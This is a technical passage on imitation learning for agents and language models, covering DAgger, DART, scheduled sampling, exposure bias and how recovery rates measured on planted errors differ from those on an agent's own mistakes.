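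In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner received only features of the screen and its own recent actions. Each round added 5,000 examples, and the score was the distance covered in a stage about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Cloning again stagnated because the planner always jumps well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never show Mario pressed up against one. The learner got stuck in that position and had no example of getting out. DAgger collected many examples of getting out and averaged 2,980 when the expert acted only in the first round. The average rose slightly, to 3,030, when the expert's share of the actions halved each round, possibly because the expert's occasional moves freed Mario and led to more varied data.

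A third test was to read handwritten words letter by letter, with the previous predicted letter as an input. A classifier that ignored the previous letter got 82% of characters right. Training with the correct previous letter raised this to 83.6%, and DAgger, which trains with the letters the classifier predicted, reached 85.5%. The gain is small, but one wrong letter is also a small part of the classifier's input, whereas an agent's own earlier output can be most of its input.

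### Low regret and a bad policy

The guarantee compares the learner with the best policy for the collected states, but doing well in those states may not mean doing well at the task. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) describes a racing car at a fork between a paved road and a dirt track. A badly initialised policy takes the dirt track and then drives it just as the expert would. Its regret is low because it disagrees with the expert only at the fork, yet it loses the race.

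They also prove that more data need not help. Their task has three decisions, each left or right, and the learner can only go always left or always right. The expert begins with left. Left usually stays correct, but with some probability, say one in four, chance diverts the run to a branch where right is correct for the remaining two decisions. Averaged over all the expert's runs, "always left" disagrees with the expert 0.5 times per run, and "always right" disagrees once. If DAgger starts from a single demonstration that chance diverted, the labels are left, right, right, so the learner picks "always right". That policy leads to the same branch in every later run and produces the same three labels, so the learner never switches. Its regret is zero because "always left" is worse in the states it has collected. Ordinary demonstrations would have corrected the mistake, since three in four of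 them go left throughout.

This trap becomes less likely with more initial demonstrations, and a learner that could tell the two branches apart would escape it. A coding agent can presumably tell a repository with a bad edit from a clean one. But the example still shows that a good average score can be misleading. If most of the labelled turns come from long stretches in `display.py`, a policy can score well on them while continuing to choose the wrong file at turn 8.

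The theorem also covers only the best policy in the sequence, while many practitioners keep the last one. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (Cheng and Boots, 2018) shows that later policies can get steadily worse. The paper studies AggreVaTe, a generalisation of DAgger that scores each action by the cost it leads to if the expert takes over. In its example, the policy outputs the same number *x* at two steps. The state at the second step is ten times the first output, and the cost is the squared gap between that state and the second output. An output of 0 gives zero cost. Starting from *x* = 1, the second state is 10, so training moves *x* to 10. The second state is then 100, and training on both rounds moves *x* to the average, 55. The next round moves it to 220, by which point the cost has risen from 81 to almost 4 million. If the multiplier is below 1, the same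 procedure converges to the optimal output of 0. Convergence therefore depends on how strongly a change in the policy changes the states it reaches.

A stricter standard is dynamic regret, which compares each policy with the best one for the states that policy visits. In *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2019) give the example of a car that has low ordinary regret because it follows lanes well, even though it is poor at avoiding collisions. Low dynamic regret would rule this out, unless no policy in the class could do better. No algorithm can guarantee low dynamic regret in general, but Lee and colleagues achieve it when the states visited change gradually enough as the policy changes. It is doubtful that this condition holds for a language-model agent, because opening one file rather than another can change everything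 it reads next.

DAgger's benefit also depends on the learner. On 100 random grid worlds, Laskey and colleagues found that DAgger clearly beat plain demonstrations when the learner was a linear classifier, but had no advantage with deep decision trees that could represent the expert. This agrees with Spencer and colleagues' easy regime, in which cloning is enough.

### Disturbing the expert

DAgger has to run bad policies, which can be dangerous with a physical robot, and it needs someone to label the results. With noise injection, the expert stays in control and demonstrates the task while a program adds random disturbances to the expert's actions, which the expert has to correct for. The training data include only the actions the expert intended, so the learner sees how to recover from the disturbances but doesn't learn to imitate them.

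DART (Disturbances for Augmenting Robot Trajectories) is a method for choosing the noise. Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *DART*, start from the gap between the learner's error in the training runs and its error in its own runs. Let *L* be the total disagreement between learner and expert over a run, with at most 1 per step, and let *ψ* describe the noise. Then

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*,\psi}[L] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[L]\,\bigr| \;\le\; T\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\hat\pi}\,\|\,p_{\pi^*,\psi}\bigr)}.$$

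The first average is over the disturbed expert's runs and the second is over the learner's. The KL divergence on the right measures how improbable the learner's runs would be if the disturbed expert were acting. It is infinite if the learner ever takes an action that the expert cannot take. If the expert is undisturbed and always takes the same action in the same state, any learner error therefore makes the bound useless. Gaussian noise makes the divergence finite by giving every action some probability. A finite divergence is not enough to make the bound useful, because the gap can never exceed *T* and the bound is below *T* only when the divergence is below 2.

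To bring it down, DART looks for the noise under which the learner's actions are most likely:

$$\min_{\psi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Bigl[-\sum_{t}\ln \pi^*_{\psi}\bigl(\hat\pi(s_t)\mid s_t\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $\pi^*_{\psi}$ is the expert with noise added. The difficulty is that the final learner doesn't exist until after data collection, so DART approximates the answer in rounds:

1. The expert gives some demonstrations under the current noise.
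2. Developers train a learner on all the demonstrations so far.
3. They compare the learner's actions with the expert's in recorded states, preferably ones held out from training, and fit the noise to the differences.
4. They rescale the noise so that the total error it simulates equals *α*, a guess at the finished learner's error, and begin the next round.

For Gaussian noise, step 3 has a simple solution. The covariance matrix, which describes the size of the noise in each control and how the controls vary together, is the average of

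$$\bigl(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\bigr)\bigl(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\bigr)^{\top}.$$

If the learner's steering is typically off by two degrees and its braking is nearly perfect, the noise will shift the steering by about two degrees and barely change the braking.

Laskey and colleagues compared DART with DAgger on four simulated walking robots, using a trained network as the expert. DART performed as well as DAgger on all four. On the hardest, a humanoid with 17 controls, it needed a third of DAgger's computing time, mainly because it retrained less often. During data collection, the expert received only 5% less reward than usual when noise was added, whereas the policies that DAgger ran received over 80% less. Four people also taught a real robot to push objects aside and reach a mustard bottle. Behavioral cloning succeeded in 49% of trials, and DART in 79% when the noise simulated three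 times the error measured at first. With six times the error, DART's success rate was 72%, perhaps because so much noise made the robot hard for people to control. This test did not include DAgger, so the evidence that the two methods perform equally well comes only from simulated robots with a network, rather than a person, as the expert.

An additional experiment suggests that, on these robots, the noise had to match the learner's errors in magnitude much more than in direction. The researchers drew random covariance matrices and scaled them to different total sizes. At a total of 0.5, the random noise did as well as DART's. At 0.005 it was far too weak, and at 5 or 10 far too strong, and the learners' losses rose drastically. Noise of equal size in every control also did badly in the main comparison, but its total was between 3 and 17, so its size may explain the failure better than its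 shape.

### Steering back to the lane

Developers of self-driving cars have used cruder disturbances for years. One common setup produces examples of recovering from drift without anyone having to drive badly. It uses three cameras, one facing forward and two shifted to the sides. A frame from the left camera looks like the view from a car that has drifted left, so developers pair it with a command to steer right.

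Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*, found that policies trained this way were not robust enough. They also added noise to a human driver's steering that built up over about a second, like real drift, instead of jumping at random. Only 12 minutes of their two hours of simulated driving contained this noise, partly because the driver found it exhausting. Without the noisy data, the share of completed trips fell from 88% to 56% in the training town and from 64% to 22% in a new one. On a small real truck, the average number of human interventions rose from 0.67 to 8.67.

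Other developers alter recorded drives. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) perturbed the expert's path to create collisions and departures from the road, then added penalties for both, since imitation alone would not teach the car to avoid them. *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) describes a similar method, with almost 10.9 million synthetic trajectories made by changing the expert's speed, shifting its lane or bending its path towards an obstacle. These supplement the driving model's own flawed outputs, which the developers thought covered too narrow a range of failures.

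A system from the company comma.ai combines shifted views with DAgger's choice of states. Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, let the policy itself drive in a simulator built from recorded trips. One version of the simulator warps the recorded image to show what the camera would have seen from the car's new position. The other uses a world model, a network that generates the next image. The correct action comes from a planning model that sees where the human driver was a few seconds later and steers back towards that point. They compared both versions with cloning from recordings:

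| Test | Cloning | Warped images | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles in the lane | 5 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Completes a lane change | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average path error on held-out recordings | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |

The cloned policy was the most accurate on recordings but the worst at driving. The driving tests deliberately started the car slightly out of position, and training on drift it had caused itself was enough for a policy to pass nearly all of them. This transfer is easy to believe for a car's position, because the view from half a metre to the left is much the same whether the policy or the test designer put the car there.

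Warped images are convincing only within about four metres of the recorded position, and the other cars don't react when the policy swerves at them. Warping also leaves visual flaws that grow with the displacement. The policy learned to infer its correction from these flaws instead of the road, so Goff and colleagues had to restrict how much information it received from each image. Artificial errors can thus contain traces of how they were made, and a policy that relies on those traces may recover well in training but badly on the road.

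### From steering to text

Injected noise can substitute for the learner's mistakes only to the extent that it resembles them. In driving, matching the noise to the mistakes takes only a few numbers. Even for the humanoid's 17 controls, a full covariance matrix needs only 153 numbers, and the experiment with random matrices suggests that getting the overall size right may account for most of the benefit. Small mismatches also matter less when controls are continuous. A car 40 centimetres off course needs nearly the same correction as one 50 centimetres off, so a learner that has seen the first can handle the second.

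Text has no comparable scale. Laskey and colleagues derive a version of their noise for discrete actions, which replaces the expert's action, with probability *ε*, by another action chosen uniformly at random. The best *ε* is the rate at which the learner disagrees with the expert. Suppose the coding agent picks `display.py` in 10% of runs, never picks any other wrong file, and works in a repository of 200 files. The fitted noise will produce mistakes at the right rate but spread them evenly over 199 wrong files, so `display.py` will come up in about one demonstration in 2,000. Most of the other files would be obviously wrong choices that a programmer would quickly reverse. Replacing random words or characters is worse, because it mostly produces commands that fail at once, and recovering from a typing error teaches little about recovering from a plausible but wrong theory of the bug.

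Another difficulty is that DART's noise has the same strength in every state, while a coding agent's serious mistakes probably cluster at a few decisions, such as where to look for the fault. An expert also corrects a disturbance as soon as it appears. That suits driving, where a car that always corrects small drifts rarely gets into large ones. In the invoice task, however, the demonstrations would show a programmer restoring `display.py` at turn 9 and would never contain the much worse state at turn 20.

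Developers can write more realistic errors by studying what their agent gets wrong, but they have to run the agent first, which removes much of the saving over DAgger. Wu and colleagues failed to teach self-correction with synthetic errors, which suggests that the mismatch between synthetic errors and a language model's own is a real obstacle.

### When the expert has no good action

DAgger uses the learner's real mistakes, so it doesn't need injected noise to resemble them, but it assumes that the expert knows how to respond to them. In a state that only the learner would reach, there may be no good action left. If an agent has deleted the only copy of a database, an expert can label the next turn with "tell the user", which is right but doesn't complete the task.

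Such a run is still useful because it includes the turn before the deletion, with a label that says what to do instead. But DAgger gives every labelled turn equal weight, so forty later turns in which no action can help may outweigh the one that mattered. In principle, AggreVaTe avoids this by scoring an action by how much worse it is than the expert's choice, so a state in which every action is equally bad has no influence on training. This requires estimating each action's long-term effect, which is harder than naming the best action.

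More often, a good action exists but the learner can't learn it along with everything else. In one simulation, Laskey and colleagues taught a linear controller to move an object to a target across a plane where the object was four times heavier in one region. The expert never entered that region, and a learner trained on its demonstrations matched it. Under DAgger, the learner did enter the heavy region, where the correct rule was different, and it never matched the expert because it had to fit one linear rule to both regions. A large language model has far more capacity than a linear controller, so this may be a minor problem for most agents, though perhaps not for those built on small models.

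Human experts have trouble with the labelling. In the same study, ten students taught a robot arm to separate one object from a cluster. After 60 demonstrations by remote control, the robot succeeded about 60% of the time. When the last 40 were instead DAgger runs, which the students labelled while watching a video at half speed, it succeeded about 40% of the time. Five of the students later labelled their own demonstrations, and their labels correlated with their original actions at only 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for extending the arm. They had to judge each movement without seeing its effect. A programmer who labels an agent's transcript has more time and can rerun the code, but she still has to choose the next step in a plan she would have abandoned several turns earlier.

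Whether a good action is available also depends on what information the expert has. The planner that Goff and colleagues used can recover from bad states and steer back to the lane only when it is given the position where the human driver ended up. A reference solution could serve the same purpose in a coding task, provided the learner can work out the recommended action from its own observations. For damage that no one can undo, developers can raise the mixing coefficient or inject noise. Both keep the runs close to the expert's usual states, so the training data will contain few of the deep error states that an unassisted agent can reach.

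## Exposure bias and scheduled sampling in text generation

DAgger and noise injection both need an expert who can respond to a bad state, and text generation has usually lacked one. A corpus records what people wrote, but it doesn't show what should follow a sentence the model generated. Researchers developed scheduled sampling to train without an expert, but the method has a basic flaw. They then argued for years about how serious exposure bias was.

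### Teacher forcing

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The standard way to train such a model is teacher forcing, in which it predicts each token of a recorded text from the true tokens before it. If the text is "the invoice is one cent too high" and the model predicts "dollar" after "the invoice is one", the training step lowers the probability of "dollar", and the next prediction still starts from "the invoice is one cent". The model therefore never has to continue from its own mistake during training. When it generates text, it continues from whatever it has written, including any mistakes.

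Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this mismatch exposure bias because training exposes the model only to real text, never to its own predictions. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, mapped text generation onto imitation learning. The prefix (the text so far) is the state, the next token is the action, and the people who wrote the corpus are the expert. Appending the token to the prefix produces the next state. Under this mapping, teacher forcing is behavioral cloning with log loss.

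In text, unlike driving, a prefix usually has many good continuations, so no single next token is correct. Arora and colleagues therefore measure the error at a prefix as the KL divergence between the writers' probabilities and the model's, and call its average over real prefixes *ε*. They borrow the limits from imitation learning, under which the total error over *T* tokens of the model's own text should lie between *Tε*, if errors don't accumulate, and *T*²*ε*. The proof of the upper limit assumes that the error at each step is at most 1, but KL divergence has no maximum. The lower limit assumes that the model does at least as badly after its own prefixes as after real ones, which need not be true.

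The expert is also harder to reach than a driver or a programmer. Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, considered it generally infeasible to have an expert annotate the model's own text, as DAgger requires. (Developers can now ask a stronger language model to do this, which is the idea behind on-policy distillation.)

### A coin flip for each token

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed a way to train on the model's own tokens without an expert. For each token of a training text, their method adds the true token to the prefix with probability $\beta_i$, and otherwise adds one that the model produces at that point. The target is still the next token of the recorded text, even when the prefix contains the model's tokens.

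The coin plays the same role as DAgger's mixing coefficient, so it favours the true tokens at first, while the model still produces only noise, and the model's own tokens later. Bengio and colleagues suggested three schedules for the *i*-th training update:

- Linear: $\beta_i = \max(\beta_{\min},\, k - ci)$, which falls at a steady rate to a chosen minimum.
- Exponential: $\beta_i = k^i$ with *k* below 1, which falls fastest at the start.
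- Inverse sigmoid: $\beta_i = k/(k + e^{i/k})$ with *k* at least 1, which stays near 1 for a while and then drops. With *k* = 1,000, it reaches one half after about 6,900 updates.

They used the inverse sigmoid to train a network that captions photographs. Both scores in the table measure overlap with human-written captions, and higher is better.

| What the prefix contained during training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
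|---|---|---|
| True tokens only | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| True tokens mixed with the model's own | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| True tokens mixed with random words | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| The model's own tokens only | 11.2 | 49.7 |

Scheduled sampling helped Bengio and colleagues win a captioning contest in 2015. One row of their results table covers training with random words in the prefix, which allows a small comparison between the model's own errors and injected ones, in training rather than in testing. Random words produced about a fifth of scheduled sampling's gain on BLEU-4 and half of its gain on CIDEr. So part of the benefit came simply from disturbing the prefix, and the rest seems to have come from using mistakes the model makes. However, the differences are small and the table has no error bars.

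On a second task, writing out a sentence's grammatical structure as a string of symbols, accuracy rose from 86.5 to 88.1. Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether training on the model's own tokens had reduced the mismatch or just prevented overfitting to a small training set of 40,000 examples. Ranzato and colleagues then tried the method, which they called Data as Demonstrator. The translation score rose from 17.7 to 20.1 and the captioning score from 27.8 to 28.2, but the headline-writing score fell from 13.0 to 12.2.

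### Why scheduled sampling learns the wrong answer

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that scheduled sampling can teach a model the wrong probabilities even with unlimited data. He reduced the problem to texts of two tokens. Let *P* be the true distribution, *Q* the model's, and *β* the probability of keeping the true first token. Scheduled sampling then minimises

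$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1 \| Q_1) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_1}\mathrm{KL}(P_{2|z} \| Q_{2|z}) + (1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_1}\mathrm{KL}(P_2 \| Q_{2|z}).$$

The first term fits the first token. The second covers the cases in which the true first token *z* stays in the prefix, and it rewards correctly predicting what follows *z*. The third covers the cases in which the model's own sample has replaced the first token. Its target is $P_2$, the overall frequency of second tokens, because the recorded second token does not depend on the *z* that the model sampled.

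Suppose half the texts in a corpus are AA and half are BB, and *β* is 0, so the first token is always the model's own sample. If the model samples A, the training text is still equally likely to be AA or BB, so the best prediction for the second token is 50/50. A model trained this way writes AB or BA half the time, although neither occurs in the corpus.

Suppose *β* is one half. When the prefix is A, half the time it is the true token, and another A always follows. The other half of the time the model sampled it, and A follows only half the time. The best prediction after A is therefore 75% A and 25% B, so a quarter of the output is AB or BA. For any *β*, the share of impossible texts is (1 − *β*)/2, which rises as the schedule lowers *β*.

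In this example, the model picks A and B as first tokens in the right proportions, so it has no mistake to recover from. With teacher forcing, it would have learned the corpus perfectly. Scheduled sampling, which is meant to prepare the model for its own errors, causes errors it would not otherwise have made.

The cause is that the reference text is fixed, so it shows what followed the true prefix but does not show what should follow a different one. Ranzato and colleagues give the example of the sentence "I took a long walk". If the model has written "I took a walk", the next target is still the fifth word of the recorded sentence, so training pushes the model towards "I took a walk walk". *Professor Forcing* (2016), which proposes a competing method, describes scheduled sampling as closely related to DAgger, but DAgger's expert sees the prefix the learner produced. If the model had produced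 A, such an expert would answer A. Scheduled sampling for the coding agent would let it make its wrong edit to `display.py` at turn 8, then train it on what the programmer did at turn 9 of the recording, perhaps running the tests on a repaired `totals.py`. Under DAgger, the programmer would instead label turn 9 with restoring `display.py`.

The flaw disappears when the right output doesn't depend on what the model has already written. In the handwriting test that Ross and colleagues used for DAgger, the image determines each letter, so the recorded letter is still the one an expert would give after the model gets an earlier letter wrong. A source sentence constrains its translation more than a news story constrains its headline, which may partly explain why Ranzato and colleagues saw gains in translation and losses in headline writing.

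Huszár argued that scheduled sampling pushes a model towards predicting each token from its position in the text rather than from the tokens before it. Such a model may well recover more easily from mistakes, because its predictions don't depend on earlier tokens, but it models language poorly. He guessed that the method had won a contest because training stopped before the model converged, at a point that happened to be better than where it began.

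### Own, shuffled and random prefixes

By 2019 researchers had published many remedies for exposure bias but few measurements of it. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reasoned that if exposure bias does harm, a model should write better after a real prefix than after one it wrote itself, and the advantage should grow with the length of the prefix. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and had it continue four kinds of prefix: real text, its own text, real text with the words shuffled, and words drawn at random. This experiment is the closest forerunner of the comparison between an agent's own errors and injected ones.

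They used two main measures. The first scores the quality and variety of the next 20 words. The second measures how far the model's probabilities for a single next word are from the true ones. Nobody knows the true probabilities for Wikipedia, so for this test they treated a large model's probabilities as the true ones and trained a smaller model on text the large one had generated. The table gives the advantage of real prefixes of 20 to 60 words over two of the alternatives.

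| Compared with | Quality of the next 20 words (BLEU) | Error in the next word's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own prefix | less than 1% better | 1–3% smaller after real text |
| Shuffled real text | 6–10% better | nearly half as large after real text |

Shuffling the prefix raised the error in the next word's probabilities by 87–89%, more than thirty times the increase from using the model's own prefixes. Replacing a random 30% of the words lowered quality by about 10%. The harm from the model's own prefixes did not grow with length. Human raters also found little difference in quality between text written after real prefixes and text written after the model's own. On a scale from 0 to 5, their ratings averaged 3.61 after 60 words of real prefix and 3.59 after 60 words of the model's own.

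He and colleagues also had the model continue generating text after a shuffled prefix before scoring its output. The damage shrank as the model generated more text. They called this self-recovery and suggested that it offsets exposure bias and keeps errors from building up.

Using shuffled text to estimate the harm from a model's own mistakes would have vastly overestimated it. But the two kinds of prefix differ in severity, because every shuffled prefix is broken, while many of the model's own prefixes contain no errors. A recovery rate counts only error states, so a fair comparison would use only the model's own prefixes that contain a bad mistake.

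"Recovery" also has a weaker meaning for a text generator than for an agent. A text generator recovers by returning to fluent, sensible prose, even if the nonsense it has already written remains in the text. By that standard the coding agent at turn 20 needs no recovery, because its helper function, two changed files and passing test are a fluent continuation of the wrong edit. He and colleagues note a related limit of their measures, that a model that ignores its prefix altogether would show no exposure bias.

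### Loops and accumulated error

The model in those tests mostly sampled each word from its full set of probabilities. Results are much worse under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Chiang and Chen gave GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the first 50 tokens of web pages and let it continue. About 93% of the passages ended in a loop of repeated words with greedy decoding, compared with fewer than 1% with sampling.

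To find out whether the model had reached unfamiliar states, Chiang and Chen counted, at each token, how many of the model's internal states on real text lay close to its current one. The count fell rapidly over the passage under greedy decoding but only slightly under sampling. The generated text already had problems before it began to loop. Chiang and Chen read 50 pairs of passages, each cut off where the repeated sentence first appeared, and could tell the generated passage from the real one 78% of the time.

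They then introduced repetition by taking five sentences from an unrelated article and adding one sentence up to three times. They measured how closely the model's continuation matched the added sentence on a scale from 0 to 1.

| The added sentence | Added once | Added twice | Added three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence of a real article | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Sentence from one of GPT-2's own loops | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.89 |

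A planted repetition therefore triggered the same behaviour as a spontaneous one, but the effect was much stronger when the repeated sentence was of a kind that GPT-2 itself gets stuck on. The experimenters placed the sentence in both rows, so the difference came from the sentence itself and not from who put it there. GPT-2 is tiny compared with current models, which rarely loop so crudely. The experiment still makes it more plausible that a dozen turns about `display.py` make another more likely.

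Arora and colleagues also tested GPT-2, using a version fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles as a stand-in for the expert. They generated passages of up to 512 tokens and calculated how far the total error exceeded *Tε*. The excess was 61% with greedy decoding, 39% with plain sampling, and 25% with a higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. The excess grew steadily with length, so they described the growth of total error as near-quadratic. However, the excess was far below the 49,900% it would reach after 500 tokens if total error were *T*²*ε*, the quadratic limit.

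The decoding method does not affect *ε*, because *ε* is measured on real prefixes, but it does change the policy and therefore the states the policy reaches. This is why a model's score on held-out text is a poor measure of how errors accumulate. As passage length varied, the log of perplexity, the standard held-out score, correlated almost perfectly with the error per step on real prefixes (0.9997) but only moderately with the error per step in the model's own text (0.40).

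Arora and colleagues objected that He and colleagues had relied on an informal definition of exposure bias, but the two teams' results conflict less than they appear to. The 39% excess reported by Arora's team and the 1–3% increase reported by He's team measure nearly the same thing, but the larger figure came from passages several times longer. Arora's team also used KL divergence, which, unlike the measure He's team used, has no maximum, so a few passages that go badly wrong can dominate the average. Finally, the small model that He's team tested had learned from the model that served as the truth. GPT-2 had not learned from its stand-in expert, so some of what Arora's team counted as error may just be GPT-2 drifting away from the style of Wikipedia. On this evidence, exposure bias did little harm to short sampled passages from models of that period, more to long ones, and a great deal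 under greedy decoding.

### Failures on correct prefixes

Exposure bias is often confused with a separate argument, that small error rates add up over a long output. If a model has a 1% chance of a wrong token at each step, the chance of at least one wrong token in 200 is about 87%. This would be true even if the model were just as accurate after its own mistakes as before them, so it doesn't depend on a mismatch between training and use. The 87% figure is alarming only if a single wrong token ruins the whole answer.

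Bachmann and Nagarajan point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) that the arithmetic also assumes the model is accurate on correct prefixes. They built a task in which the model is inaccurate even on those. Several paths lead out from a central start node, and the model has to write down the one that ends at a given goal. It receives the start, the goal and all the links in random order. Working backwards from the goal would be easy, because only one link leads to each node.

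Teacher forcing stops the model from learning this:

1. During training, the prefix includes the correct path so far. From the second node onwards, the model can find the next one by looking up the link that starts at the previous node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues.
2. Once the model has learned the cheat, the later nodes have nothing more to teach it.
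3. The first node is the only one that requires planning, and the model has to learn the whole backward search from that single token. A search that is right in all but one step gives the same wrong answers as a useless one, so there is no gradual progress to build on.

The models reached 100% accuracy on up to 200,000 training graphs, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking a path at random, or about 20% accuracy with five paths. Training on the path in reverse order removes the difficult first choice, and even models trained from scratch could then solve the task.

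The model fails on its first token, when the prefix contains only the question, so exposure bias can't explain this failure. But an early mistake like this can lead to exposure bias, because the model then has to continue from a prefix it never saw in training, as *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes. Similarly, exposure bias can't explain why the agent in the invoice run chose `display.py` at turn 8, when everything in its history was correct, but it might explain turns 9 to 20.

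Bachmann and Nagarajan also put a randomly chosen first node into the prefix. The models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Unlike most planted errors, a wrong node planted this way matches the models' own mistakes, because these models choose their first node at random anyway. An experimenter could therefore use planted errors to learn exactly what happens after the models make their own.

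### Training on the model's own output

Reinforcement learning removes the mismatch in another way. The model writes a whole text, receives a score for it, and becomes more likely to write texts that score well. Ranzato and colleagues used an algorithm called REINFORCE, in which the training signal at each token is proportional to

$$(r - \bar r_t)\,\bigl(p_t - \mathbf{1}_{w_t}\bigr),$$

where *r* is the final score, $\bar r_t$ the score expected at that point, $p_t$ the model's probabilities and $\mathbf{1}_{w_t}$ a vector that marks the token it chose. The formula is almost the same as for teacher forcing, but the target is the model's own token. Training makes that token likelier if the text scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse.

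The method never converged in a reasonable time from a random start because there are far too many possible texts. MIXER solves this by starting with ordinary teacher forcing, then letting the model write the last two or three tokens of each text, then a few more, until it writes everything. Scores rose from 13.0 to 16.2 for headline generation, from 17.7 to 20.7 for translation and from 27.8 to 29.2 for captioning.

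These gains are confounded as evidence about exposure bias, because MIXER also trained directly on the score used in the test. For headlines, a version trained on one score, ROUGE, got only 5.8 on another, BLEU, where plain teacher forcing got 8.2. This version and the one trained on BLEU both trained on their own prefixes, so much of the improvement probably came from training on the test score.

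Developers now train agents on their own runs in broadly this way, and two of the problems above then largely disappear. The agent has seen histories that it produced itself, mistakes included. And there is no fixed reference to point it in the wrong direction, because the score depends on how the run turned out. If the agent edits `display.py`, restores it and fixes `totals.py`, it gets credit for the recovery. (It gets some credit for the wrong edit too, though over many runs that edit should lose out, because runs that contain it succeed less often.)

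The agent still depends on the state distribution it was trained on. It practises recovery only from the mistakes it makes on the training tasks. As it improves, it makes fewer of those mistakes and gets less practice, while users' repositories and tools lead to new ones. Failures like the one on the path task may also persist. Once a model has learned to follow a path, a score for the whole answer indicates only whether the first node was right, which is the same weak signal that teacher forcing left it with.

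Training a model on its own output can also reverse the mismatch. He et al. tested ScratchGAN, a text generator trained entirely on its own output, with feedback from a second network that classified text as real or generated. Its next-word probabilities were mostly more accurate after its own prefixes than after real ones. RankGAN, a similar system that began with teacher forcing, as language-model agents do, still did slightly better after real text, so the reversal isn't guaranteed. Where it occurs, an agent's own failed runs resemble its training data more closely than a transcript edited by an experimenter does. The agent's recovery rate on planted errors could then be too low for reasons unrelated to how hard the errors are to fix.

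## Recovery rate as an average over error states

An agent's recovery rate on planted errors can be higher or lower than its recovery rate after its own mistakes. The gap depends on how much the chance of recovery varies between error states, and on how much the two kinds of error differ in how often they lead to each state.

### Two averages of one function

Fix the agent, and let *r*(*s*) be its chance of completing the task from error state *s*. Let *q*(*s*) be the share of an experimenter's planted errors that lead to state *s*, and *d*(*s*) the share of the agent's own errors that do. The experimenter measures the first of these averages, and the agent's users get the second:

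$$R_q=\sum_s q(s)\,r(s), \qquad R_d=\sum_s d(s)\,r(s).$$

Both sums contain the same function *r*, so this is covariate shift, with the error state as the input and recovery as the output. The recovery rate *R*(*π*; *E*) is the special case of $R_q$ in which every state in *E* has equal weight.

The *d* in this formula is a distribution over error states only, whereas $d_\pi$ covers all the states of a run. It counts each mistake once, in the state right after the agent makes it. Counting every turn would give too much weight to mistakes that last many turns. In the invoice task, the agent is in an error state after each of the 13 turns from turn 8 to turn 20. If the agent makes a different mistake in another run and fixes it after one turn, the two runs have 14 error states in total, and a random draw from them will pick the longer-lasting mistake 13 times out of 14.

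To limit the gap between the two averages, measure how far apart *q* and *d* are by their total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(q,d)=\tfrac12\sum_s |q(s)-d(s)|.$$

This is the share of planted errors that the experimenter would have to move to other states to match the agent's own errors. Moving one percentage point changes the average by at most one percentage point times the difference between the highest and lowest values of *r*. Therefore

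$$|R_q-R_d|\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(q,d)\,\bigl(r_{\max}-r_{\min}\bigr).$$

The choice of planted errors doesn't affect the measured recovery rate if the agent is equally likely to recover from every error state. But if recovery varies a lot between states, the experimenter has to plant errors in the same proportions as the agent makes them.

### An agent with a weak spot

In a hypothetical example, 90% of a coding agent's steps are routine, such as reading a file or running a command. The agent makes a mistake on 2% of these steps and recovers from 90% of those mistakes. The other 10% of steps are weak spots, such as deciding which file to edit. The agent makes a mistake on 40% of these steps and recovers from only 20% of those mistakes.

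In 1,000 steps, the agent makes 18 mistakes at routine steps and 40 at weak spots, so 69% of its errors occur at weak spots, which make up a tenth of its steps. An experimenter who plants errors at steps chosen uniformly at random puts only 10% of them at weak spots.

| | Routine steps | Weak spots | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery | 90% | 20% | |
| Share of planted errors | 90% | 10% | 83% |
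| Share of the agent's own errors | 31% | 69% | 41.7% |

The total variation distance is 0.59 and the range of *r* is 0.7. Their product, 0.413, equals the gap between 83% and 41.7%, which is always the case when there are only two kinds of error state.

Computer engineers dealt with a similar problem when they tested fault-tolerant machines by injecting faults. Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, combined the results of such tests with a separate model of how often faults occur. Their reliability formula adds the chance that no fault occurs to the chance that one occurs and the system handles it. Similarly, if an agent makes one serious mistake in 30% of its runs and succeeds in all the others, its success rate is 0.7 + 0.3*R*, where *R* is its recovery rate. Using the recovery rate from planted errors gives a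 predicted success rate of 94.9%, but the agent achieves 82.5%, so it fails more than three times as often as predicted.

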